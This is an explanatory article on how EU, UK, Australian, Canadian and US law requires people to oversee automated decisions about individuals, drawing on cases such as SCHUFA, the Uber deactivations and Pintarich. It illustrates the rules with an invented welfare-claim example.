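# Human oversight of automated decisions in law: four legal approaches, and whether oversight must improve decisions to be worth requiring

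## What human oversight of an automated decision means

Human oversight of automated decisions is a person's power and duty to check, change or stop what a computer system decides or recommends about people while the system is in use. Such systems score borrowers, screen job applicants and sort benefit claims. Many laws let public agencies and companies use them only if a person takes some part, but the laws differ widely in what that person must do.

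Suppose a woman who lost her job two months ago claims income support from a welfare agency. A statistical model, which the agency trained on past claims, compares her application with a payroll register, finds a wage there and recommends refusal. The register is out of date. Her file holds a letter from her former employer confirming the dismissal, but the model does not process letters. An official sees the recommendation and must decide how to act on it. The case is invented but plausible. *How context matters* (2025), an article in the Journal of European Social Policy, examines the capacity of frontline welfare staff to oversee automated systems that agencies increasingly use for "life-altering decisions".

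### The official and the model

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or in effect settles, using rules or a statistical model. The refusal would be one if the agency's software sent it out by itself. If the official treats the recommendation as advice and then decides, the agency is using the model for decision support. If the official finds the letter and grants the claim, they override the model, meaning they depart from its output.

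An official might also click "refuse" without opening the file. The definition says "in effect settles" to cover this kind of rubber-stamping, where the official formally makes the decision but the model's output determines it. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar arrangement in the SCHUFA case and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision (Baum and Laux, 2026, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*).

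A human in the loop must act before each decision takes effect. A human on the loop supervises a system that runs without her and steps in when needed. Baum, a computer scientist, and Laux, a legal scholar, compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. They distinguish the two by what would happen if the person were absent. When the agency's official goes home sick, the claim waits on her desk if she is in the loop, but the refusal still goes out that night if she is on the loop.

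The timing of supervision also matters. An official who watches refusals as the system produces them can stop this one before the agency sends it. In Baum and Laux's scheme, an official who audits the week's log every Friday can change how the system treats later claims, but that doesn't help this claimant. They also count someone who sets limits on the system in advance as a supervisor, provided she can revise those limits in light of how it performs. At the agency, she might bar the model from recommending refusal based on the payroll register alone.

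The official's role also depends on which decision is being considered. If the agency pays low-risk claims automatically and sends only doubtful ones to staff, the official is in the loop for refusals but not for payments. Nobody reviews a claim that the model wrongly clears.

Writers define these terms differently. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, use "human in the loop" for any design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into an automated system at strategic points, which would include the supervisor as well as the approver. Baum and Laux define "human oversight" more narrowly, as the work of someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. Having to approve every refusal puts a clerk in the loop but does not by itself make her an overseer in this sense. The distinction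 is a useful warning, but the definition is too narrow for a survey of the law because legal writing, as Baum and Laux themselves complain, frequently equates oversight with a human presence in the chain of decision. The wider sense, a power and duty to check, change or stop an automated decision, covers the clerk without assuming that she does it well.

Another term, "meaningful human involvement", describes how well she does it. Roughly, it means involvement that can change the outcome, as opposed to a formal signature, though statutes define it differently. According to Wagner and colleagues, whether involvement is meaningful depends in practice on the person's options, the data in front of her, the time she has and her liability. The official in the example may have full legal authority to grant the claim but be unable to use it if her screen shows only a score and her target is forty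 files an hour.

### From the French law of 1978 to the present rules

France adopted this legal idea in its first data protection statute, the law of 6 January 1978, several decades before the current interest in artificial intelligence. The final text, the French Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), contains two prohibitions. Courts may not base a decision that involves an appraisal of human conduct on automated processing of data that describes the person's profile or personality. Administrative bodies and private parties may not base such a decision *solely* on that processing. The French text marks the difference with the adjective *seul* ("sole"). A welfare office could therefore rely on an automated profile if it also relied on something else, but a court could not rely on one at all. The next article gave everyone a right to know and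 contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

Few countries followed at first. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), a study of the early European rules, finds comparable provisions only in Portugal's 1991 law and Spain's 1992 law. The idea spread when the European Union put it into Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which told member states to give every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing of data". The right covered decisions that had legal or otherwise significant effects and were based on processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. The directive allowed conditional exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

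Bygrave quotes two reasons from the drafting papers for why the European Commission, which proposed the directive, wanted a person involved. In 1990 the Commission wrote that individuals have an interest in taking part in decisions that are important to them, and that they lose this when institutions decide on the sole basis of their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that human decision-makers may give a machine's result too much weight and abdicate their own responsibilities, because the result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character".

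Neither reason is quite a claim that humans decide more accurately than machines. The drafters had some concern for accuracy, and Bygrave mentions how misleading a person's data can be. But he and a co-author had argued in 1995 that the interest in non-automated decisions rests on a concern for human dignity and is not simply about mistakes. And if people tend to defer to machines, which was the 1992 worry, then putting a person next to the machine does not obviously solve the problem.

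In the Commission's illustration, a bank could grant a loan on an automatic score alone. If the score was negative, the bank should safeguard the applicant's interests, for example by postponing its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Under the same approach, a welfare agency could let the model approve claims, but a person would have to look at the file of the woman in the example before the agency finally refused her claim.

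It is less certain that Article 15 would have covered her. Bygrave considers a fully automated decision on a retirement pension based only on income and assets. He finds no obvious answer, since such figures reveal little about a person's character, but on balance he thinks there are solid grounds for including it. Read strictly, the word "solely" would leave the provision covering nothing, because people write the programs and so no decision is wholly automatic. Bygrave therefore reads the provision as covering decisions where nobody exercises real influence on the outcome. That includes a decision that someone signs without actively assessing the machine's result, so rubber-stamping would not have exempted the agency.

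In 2016 the EU replaced the directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing" but drops the express condition that the processing evaluate personal aspects. It also adds the person's explicit consent to the exceptions. Article 22 still applies in the EU, but the United Kingdom has replaced its version with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's legal reference page *Automated individual decision-making*. The Commission has proposed reworking the EU article, but an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appears to have removed that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

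Newer legislation starts from the AI system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it places duties on the providers of those systems, as Leiden University (2026) explains in presenting a commentary by the legal scholar Melanie Fink. According to Baum and Laux, the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a human was present in the chain of decision, while the wording of Article 14 concerns whether a human was effective as an overseer. Bygrave's reading of "solely" makes this contrast less sharp, because in his view mere presence was never enough under Article 22 either.

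### Four things a law can ask of the official

Laws that require a person to be involved in automated decisions fall into four rough groups, according to what that person must do. The grouping is meant to make the statutes easier to navigate. Ben Green and Jake Goldenfein, two scholars of automated government, have their own classifications.

Some laws require a person to *take part* in a decision so that it is not solely automated. Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive did this, and Article 22 of the GDPR still does. At the agency, an official has to look at the woman's claim before the refusal takes effect and be able to influence the result. The official may give the model's recommendation a great deal of weight, and the basic rule doesn't specify who the official must be.

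Other laws require a person to *make the final decision*. They give the power to decide to a judge, a doctor or an official of a certain rank, and a computer system can at most inform that person's decision. Under such a law, the welfare official has to decide the claim herself, treating the model's output as one piece of evidence among others. France's 1978 rule for the courts was an early and strict rule of a similar kind. It barred judges from basing a judgment on an automated profile, even as one ground among several.

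A legislature can also let the machine decide and give people a right to have someone *review the decision afterwards on request*. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional law, cites Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, under which an online platform may remove a post automatically but must involve "appropriately qualified staff" once the user complains. In the welfare case, the system would refuse the claim without an official's involvement, and a reviewer would read the employer's letter only after the woman objected. (A reviewer is anyone who checks a system's output, whatever title the law uses.) If a claimant does not object, no person looks at the case. The scope of the review also matters. Bygrave thought that a successful objection under Article 15 obliged an organisation to re-examine critically the criteria behind its decision, but not to change them.

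Article 14 of the AI Act takes the remaining approach, which is to have people *supervise a system designed to be supervised*. Before any claim arrives, the provider has to build a system that a person can follow and stop, and the agency has to find and train that person. She may never open this particular file, but she might notice that refusals have jumped among people who recently lost their jobs, and she can halt the model while someone checks the payroll register. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, likewise treats oversight as a matter of organisation. Its checklist, EDPS (2026), ties the effectiveness of oversight to its design and implementation, and calls for more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk to people is high.

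One law may combine several of these. Article 22 of the GDPR requires participation as a general rule, and where it permits a solely automated decision under a contract or by consent, it gives the person a right to human intervention. An agency may also fall under more than one statute. Baum and Laux advise against relying on the same official to fill all the roles, because someone who has to act for the process to run is in effect a component of it and may lack the critical distance that supervision needs. Where there is no other candidate, they suggest a structurally independent overseer at a higher level.

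### Whether an official who improves nothing is worth requiring

Suppose the agency runs a trial in which half of the claims go through the model alone and half go through the model and an official. An independent panel then checks all the files and finds as many wrong refusals in one half as in the other, affecting the same sorts of people. The official has therefore not improved decision quality, meaning how often decisions are correct and how the errors are distributed, judged by a stated standard. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other available information, such as the employer's letter, is reason to depart from it. Is there still a reason to require the official?

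On one common view, human oversight is a safeguard, which makes it hard to see why the law should require it if it doesn't improve decisions. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, calls it a fundamental safeguard against inappropriate judgments by machines about people. If oversight doesn't prevent such judgments, the agency could spend the official's salary on a better payroll register instead. Ineffective oversight could even do harm if it becomes an excuse to cut back other safeguards, which Fink warns against in the discussion that Leiden University reports.

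The Commission's reasons of 1990 and 1992 do not depend on whether oversight reduces errors. A claimant may have an interest in putting her case to someone who can respond to it, and the public may want a named person to answer for a refusal. But these reasons still require an official who takes an active part in the decision. Verfassungsblog asks whether the mere presence of a human implies accountability or is largely symbolic.

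The question has an explanatory sense, why legislatures require oversight, and a normative sense, whether they should. Discussions of oversight often confuse the two. Legislatures may believe that oversight prevents errors. They may also value its political utility, meaning its usefulness in making automation acceptable, settling conflicts of interest or assigning responsibility, apart from any effect on the decisions. Drafting papers and the history of negotiations provide evidence of these motives. For whether legislatures should require oversight, the agency's trial matters a great deal, as do the cost of employing the official and the value of whatever else she provides.

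Answering the question in one sense does not answer it in the other. A parliament might insist on an official mainly to quiet opposition to the model, and she might still catch the payroll error every time. A parliament might also expect her to catch such errors and be wrong.

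## Limits on decisions made solely by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR requires organisations in the EU to involve a person in certain decisions about people. Its first paragraph gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The processing may include profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, reliability or performance at work. The second paragraph lists three exceptions.

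In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22(1) contains "a prohibition in principle", which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains, although the word "right" suggests that a person has to claim it. EU regulators had already taken that view in their guidance, as Biber (2024) notes in *Between Humans and Machines*, a chapter on how European courts have interpreted automated decision-making. The welfare agency whose model recommends refusing the woman's claim therefore has to work out whether Article 22 allows automated refusals before it sends any. If she only had a right to object, the agency could automate every refusal and respond only to people who objected.

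### What the prohibition covers

The prohibition applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court of Justice reads the word broadly, partly because under recital 71, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, a decision "may include a measure". The recital's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

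Refusing a benefit claim has a legal effect, because it settles whether the agency owes the claimant money. It is harder to tell when an effect is "similarly significant". Under the regulators' guidance, the effect must be more than trivial and important enough to deserve attention, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*.

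The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from several public bodies and produce risk reports on people it might want to investigate for welfare fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that a report had a significant effect on the person's private life, but no legal effect. As Biber explains, the court left open whether the reports were automated decisions under the GDPR, because it ruled against the legislation under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. A flag that merely starts an investigation could therefore fall under Article 22 before anyone has lost any money, but the judgment doesn't establish that it does.

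As worded, Article 22 also covers decisions in a person's favour. If the agency's software pays a low-risk claim by itself, the payment has a legal effect, so the agency would need an exception, though few claimants are likely to complain.

Article 22 permits a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. A lender might rely on the contract exception. A welfare agency has no contract with its claimants, and consent looks like a poor basis when someone has no other source of income, so the agency would normally rely on a law. Recital 71 lists fraud and tax-evasion monitoring among the purposes a law may authorise. But the Court of Justice added that such a law must also respect the GDPR's general data-processing rules, including fairness and accuracy,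 so a parliament cannot simply declare a system exempt.

Even where an exception applies, decisions may not rest on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Under Recital 71, automated measures also should not concern a child. Hunton Andrews Kurth reports that the regulators did not treat this as an absolute ban and gave protecting a child's welfare as a possible reason to depart from it.

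### How adding a person avoids the rule

These limits apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and the organisation itself controls whether a person takes part. An agency with no statutory authority to refuse claims automatically could ask parliament for it, but legislation would take time and have to include safeguards. Alternatively, the agency could have an official confirm each refusal with a click. If her click counts as involvement, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. The agency then needs no exception and doesn't have to provide the article's safeguards, such as human intervention on request, even though the claimant gets the same refusal.

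Bygrave had seen this problem in the 1995 directive and argued that a signature without any active assessment should not count. EU data protection authorities took a similar position on the GDPR in the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). The guidelines do not bind courts, because the Working Party was an advisory body, but the European Data Protection Board endorsed them in 2018 and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal has since relied on them.

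The guidelines distinguish meaningful oversight from "a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth, the reviewer should also assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything the affected person adds. At the agency, authority would mean that the official can grant a claim against the model's recommendation. Competence would mean knowing the benefit rules and understanding that the payroll register can be out of date. The relevant data would include the employer's letter.

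An organisation can meet some of these requirements on paper more easily than others. A job description can establish authority, and a training certificate is some evidence of competence, but neither document shows that the official read the letter before refusing this particular claim.

### The SCHUFA judgment: a score as the decision

Credit scoring raises a version of the problem in which one company runs the machine and another employs the person. SCHUFA, a private German firm, estimates how likely consumers are to pay what they owe. It assigns each consumer to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that she will behave as others in that group have.

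A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the Court of Justice calls OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

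If SCHUFA was right that it had decided nothing, it did not have to explain its logic to OQ, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The Court of Justice treated this as a gap in legal protection. It also saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 if the law regarded a score as only preparation for someone else's decision.

The court therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. The Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judgment, had reached much the same conclusion. Biber reports that he thought such a score tends to predetermine the bank's answer, leaving the bank's own step purely formal.

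The judgment contains very little about the word "solely". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA produces its scores automatically, and the hard question was whether a score could be a decision at all. The court held that it could. A loan officer at the bank therefore cannot change how the score is classified, because she becomes involved only after the automated decision has been made. A bank that follows scores almost without exception cannot take them outside Article 22 by having an employee sign the letter.

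This ruling closes one loophole, but its boundary is vague. The judges also described the score as playing "a determining role", and they gave no percentage or other measure for either phrase. Oddly, SCHUFA's legal position also depends on how its customers use the score, which SCHUFA cannot tell from its own records. The same score might be a decision when one bank nearly always follows it, but only information when another bank weighs it against payslips and a conversation with the applicant.

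The ruling applies fairly directly to a welfare agency that buys risk scores from an outside firm and lets them determine its refusals. Its application to an agency that runs its own model is less certain. The court's reasoning concerned an arrangement with three parties, and the gap over explanations does not arise if the same agency holds both the model and the claimant's file. But an agency could just as easily try to avoid the rule by describing its own model's output as preparatory. A court could well extend the reasoning to prevent this, though it could reach the same result by asking whether the agency's official played any part in the decision.

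SCHUFA's scoring therefore needed an exception. German law had a provision on credit scores, but the referring court seriously doubted that it was adequate, because it regulated how companies use a score and not how they produce one.

### The Uber rulings: symbolic involvement

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether human reviewers at Uber had done enough. Uber had accused four drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts, so they could no longer work through the platform. Its software looks for suspicious patterns, such as a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. Two employees of a risk team had to agree before Uber deactivated a flagged driver's account, according to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*, which summarises the first judgment in the case, from 2021.

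Uber also had internal protocols that required employees to analyse facts beyond the software's output to confirm or rule out fraud, as *Uber judgment*, a summary by another law firm, BDK Advokati, explains. On paper, this process is more demanding than the welfare agency's, where one official decides alone. The court of first instance accepted the human review. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, notes that the Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023. The appeal court held that, for three of the four drivers, Uber had not shown the employees' work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

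Several facts counted against Uber. Its own privacy statement described deactivating users for fraud as automated decision-making. In its messages to these three drivers, Uber accused them of fraud without mentioning any specific conduct. It did not explain how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and only then made a final decision, according to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*.

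Biber adds that the court considered the risk team's location in Kraków, Poland. That seems weak evidence by itself, since someone in Kraków can read a file as well as someone in Amsterdam. The lack of contact with the drivers matters more, because a driver may know of an innocent reason for repeated cancellations that isn't in any database.

The remaining driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed him before it deactivated his account, and its message to him described the behaviour in question. The company's account of the interview was undisputed, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a human had intervened. The software and risk team were the same as in the other drivers' cases, so the interview seems to have made the difference. An interview is good evidence that the reviewer could learn something new, but weaker evidence that the driver's answer could have changed her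 mind. In its own comment on the case, BDK Advokati says that the person who intervenes must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The finding also determined who was entitled to an explanation. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decision-making, and the Court of Appeal limited this right to solely automated decisions. The three drivers whom nobody had contacted were entitled to the information, but the driver who had been interviewed was not.

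Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), criticises this limit. The regulation grants the information "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers, and he argues that the phrase can just as well support a wider right. The Austrian data protection authority read it that way in 2020, when it upheld a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš concedes that the Dutch court's reading is understandable because the provision is unclear. But he points out that an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and that those affected then have the same interest in knowing how it works.

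Under the Dutch reading, an organisation has two reasons to add a human reviewer, because doing so removes both the prohibition and the duty to explain. The welfare claimant would be worst off if an official did just enough to count as involved. Article 22 would then not protect her, and the duty to explain would not entitle her to learn that the model had relied on the payroll register.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority also fined Uber nearly €825 million over deactivations in which it found that no human had taken part. The case covered temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions*, an account by CNIL, the French data protection authority, which worked with its Dutch counterpart on the investigation. The Dutch regulator thus applied Article 22 to suspensions as well as dismissals.

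Uber disputes part of this, saying that suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a news report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. Cripps' *Uber's €825 million fine*, a law firm's note, refers to an appeal process and puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion. The fine would be a little under 2% of that, roughly half the 4% maximum that Cripps cites.

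### A statutory test in the United Kingdom

In the EU, guidance and case law distinguish real human involvement from token involvement. The United Kingdom has legislated on the distinction in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which uses "meaningful human involvement" as the test. According to *Article 22A*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's unofficial copy of the new text, anyone who applies the test must consider, "among other things", how far the decision-maker reached the decision by means of profiling.

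This factor concerns the machine's share in the decision, whereas the EU guidelines concentrate on the person's powers and conduct. The two can therefore lead to different assessments of the same case. Suppose an official reads every document and has full authority, but is instructed to give the model's risk score great weight. She does well under the EU guidelines. Under the British provision, the heavy reliance on profiling counts against treating her involvement as meaningful, though it need not be decisive. SCHUFA raised a similar question about how strongly a lender draws on a score.

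The factor is less helpful where the machine does little profiling. If the agency's software only checks whether a form arrived before the deadline, it hardly evaluates anything about the claimant, yet an official may approve the resulting refusal without opening the file. The words "among other things" leave room to consider the official's lack of review, but regulators and courts still have much to decide, including how much of the file an official must read.

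### Evidence that a person was involved

An organisation that relies on human involvement should be ready to prove it. The GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they process data lawfully, and Uber lost largely because it could not explain what its employees had contributed. The Spanish data protection authority has published criteria for assessing a person's part in a decision objectively. According to Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*, they include competence, meaning whether the person has the authority or an assigned task that allows her to change the result. The welfare agency could show this with a written delegation of powers. After the Uber rulings, it would also want evidence of how its officials use those powers.

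An assessment of the official's involvement can start with whether she had access to the file. If her screen shows only a score and two buttons, she cannot have weighed the employer's letter, however long she looked at the screen. If she does have access, the agency's logs can record whether she opened the letter before refusing the claim. She may have opened it without reading it, so the log is much better for disproving her involvement than for proving it. A note of her reasons that mentions the letter would be stronger evidence of involvement, unless the software wrote the note.

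Time per case is informative if one knows how long the work takes. An official who handles forty files an hour spends an average of ninety seconds on each. If reading an application and its attachments properly takes four minutes, she cannot be doing so for every claim. But the average can mislead, because she might spend thirty seconds on each of thirty simple claims and four and a half minutes on each of the other ten. An inspector would therefore need separate times for refusals, and preferably for refusals with documents that the model did not process. Even then, a long time on screen may only mean that she was away from her desk.

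The override rate, the share of recommendations from which officials depart, is easy to count but easy to misread, because it depends on both the accuracy of the model and the behaviour of the official. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that the official corrects, and *f* the share of right ones that the official mistakenly overturns. The override rate is then *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. Very different officials can have the same override rate, as these invented results for 1,000 recommended refusals show.

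| Official and model | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones overturned | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful official, accurate model | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| Hurried official, poor model | 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| Official who overturns at random, poor model | 200 | 4 | 16 | 2% |

A low override rate alone doesn't prove whether the official is rubber-stamping the model's decisions or the model is so good that she rarely has to intervene. A rate of zero has the same problem, since an official who reads every page of a correct file will also agree with the model. Setting a higher target doesn't solve this, because staff told to overturn 10% of decisions could choose them at random.

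This need not conflict with SCHUFA. The finding that banks refused loans "in almost all cases" after a low score helped to bring the score under Article 22, but the Court of Justice was also working from the premise that lenders drew strongly on the score. Near-total agreement between scores and lending decisions is consistent with that premise but does not prove it. If the score was accurate, a bank that ignored it and examined each applicant's finances itself might refuse nearly all the same people.

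To tell these possibilities apart, the agency could have other officials re-decide a random sample of the claims using the full file but not the model's recommendation. Their decisions would give a rough estimate of how often the model is wrong, and so of how many errors the first official missed. The agency could also check the access logs. If they showed that she opened the attachments in only five of the 1,000 cases, and the claims depended on those attachments, she was not the careful official, even though her override rate is the same.

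## Laws that reserve the final decision to a person

It is hard to prove that an official really took part in a decision. A legislature can avoid disputes over whether a decision was "solely" automated by giving the decision to a person and letting the machine only advise. A welfare agency then can't escape the rule by adding an official who clicks "refuse", because the law already requires a person to decide.

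### Powers that officials may not hand over

Common-law countries had rules reserving decisions to particular people long before agencies used statistical models. When a statute gives a power to a particular official, only that official or someone the statute allows her to authorise may use it. If a benefits act lets a department head and her delegates decide claims, an outside contractor can't decide them, and neither can a computer program without further authority.

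The official must also exercise any discretion that the statute gives her. She may follow a general policy, but she must be willing to depart from it when a particular case calls for that. Lawyers say that an official who is unwilling to do so "fetters" her discretion. If the welfare official has a choice and refuses every claim with a high risk score, she has arguably fettered her discretion, even though she signed each letter herself.

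Australian courts have gone further and required an "active intellectual process" from officials who must consider something. In *Addressing Disconnection*, an article on automation and Australian administrative law, Huggins (2021) asks whether an official who relies on an automated system without such a process has failed to consider relevant matters, but she leaves the question open. If the answer is yes, the official in the welfare example would have to read the employer's letter, assuming the benefits act makes the end of a job relevant to the claim.

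Parliaments can relax these rules, and Australia's often has. Huggins lists more than twenty federal statutes that let computers make decisions on behalf of the responsible officer, including one on social security. Such a provision allows a computer to decide, but doesn't make the decision lawful in other respects. Under the "robodebt" scheme, which began in 2016, an automated system raised welfare debts based on averaged annual income, although the law required the agency to use what people had earned each fortnight. In 2019 a Federal Court judge noted that a debt calculated this way was not based on "probative material".

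### Pintarich: a letter without a decision

Without such a provision, a court may have to rule on whether something a computer produced is a decision at all. An Australian taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, owed about A$1.16 million in November 2014, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, according to the law firm HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision?* (2018). He asked the tax office to cancel the interest and agree to a payment arrangement. *Decisions, decisions, decisions*, a note by another law firm, Sladen Legal, explains that an officer with delegated power entered information into a computer-based template. The tax office sent him a letter in December.

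The letter said the tax office would accept a specified lump sum if the taxpayer paid it by 30 January 2015. The natural reading was that this payment would clear both the tax and the interest. The tax office maintained that it had never decided to cancel the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with the tax office. According to *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, they held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. The letter could serve as the manifestation, but the judges found that nobody had gone through the mental process, so there was no decision to cancel the interest.

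Justice Kerr, dissenting, observed that complex decisions made without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional" (quoted in Huggins), and he thought the legal idea of a decision had to take account of this. His position also makes practical sense, because Mr Pintarich could not tell from the letter what the officer had been thinking. If an agency can disown a letter by showing that nobody had thought about its contents, it benefits from its own carelessness, and the people who receive its letters can't safely rely on them. Huggins also has the wider worry that, because some routes to judicial review are open only against a "decision", a test that requires human thought could put a growing share of government action beyond the courts.

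The majority's view has merits too. Tax offices send many letters from templates, and on the dissenting view a badly chosen template might cost the public A$335,000 that no authorised person had agreed to give up. The majority also took seriously that Parliament gave the power to an official, so a template can't exercise it.

Still, in this case the requirement of human thought protected the agency rather than the citizen. If software refused the woman's claim for income support without an official considering it, it seems that no refusal took place under the majority's test. The agency would still owe her a decision, which is useful, but she might have nothing to appeal. If an official glanced at the score and clicked, some mental process occurred, but the test doesn't specify how much is enough.

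A court could let people rely on what an authorised official sends them and still set aside a refusal that no person had considered. That would address Kerr's concern for the recipient while preserving the idea that some powers belong to people.

### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out when a person must decide. It took effect in April 2019 and binds about 97 federal institutions. It covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, gives the example of a system that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by adding an official to the process, though an organisation might avoid Article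 22 of the GDPR that way. The directive doesn't cover systems that only do calculations or apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age.

The official's role depends on the system's impact level. To find the level, a department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk answers can add up to 169 points, and the level is based on the department's score as a percentage of that maximum. The requirements in this table come from the directive's 2023 text.

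| Level | Expected impact | Risk score | Must a person make the final decision? | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | No | None | None |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | No | Documentation | None |
| III | High | 51–75% | Yes | Documentation and completed courses | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | Yes | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion | Treasury Board |

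For Levels III and IV, the rule is "The final decision must be made by a human". The department must also build "specific human intervention points" into the process leading up to that decision.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lets a department deduct 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk. This deduction can remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision. Suppose a system scores 95 of the 169 risk points, or 56%, which puts it in Level III. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the risk score falls to about 81, or 48%. That moves the system to Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. Consultation and good data help earn these points and are valuable, but they do not make a wrong refusal any less harmful to the claimant.

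The tool's instructions also tell staff to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. If the question is about risk, not knowing the answer can therefore lower the level. Departments must publish the results, so an outsider could notice a doubtful answer, though probably not one that depends on facts only the department has.

It isn't obvious which level the welfare agency's model would fall under. Level II impacts are likely to be reversible and short-term, while Level III impacts can be difficult to reverse and are ongoing. The agency might say the impact is reversible because the woman can appeal and receive back payments, but those payments won't restore her home if she loses it while she waits.

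The directive requires much more evidence about the system than about what an officer did with a particular file. Besides the assessment, departments must publish an expert review, or a summary of it, for any system at Level II or above, and they must document the system's decisions. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) examines a system that the immigration department uses to sort visitor visa applications. The department's assessment states that officers make the final decision on each application and make all refusals. But the paper finds that the expert review, by the National Research Council, mainly evaluated the modelling and not how officers reached decisions.

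Visa officers don't learn the sorting rules or receive the system's analysis, so they can't defer to a score. The welfare agency could copy this feature. The sorting could still affect visa applicants if officers examined some groups of files less closely than others.

The Canadian government amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A November 2024 draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the requirement that a person make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and added that people must review the system's output "for accuracy and appropriateness". It also proposed that departments record overrides and tell refused clients how officers had used the output. Those two duties would produce evidence about how officials handle individual files. The assessment tool's page, dated May 2026,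 still lists human involvement among the requirements that increase with the impact level.

### American laws on officials and professions

Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition applies only to state and local government. Agencies that use the technology for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects "must ensure that those decisions are subject to meaningful human review" (Washington State Legislature, *Meaningful human review*, 2020). These include decisions about housing, employment, health care and access to basic necessities such as food. A welfare agency that refused to pay people whose faces didn't match their identity photographs would probably have to provide this review.

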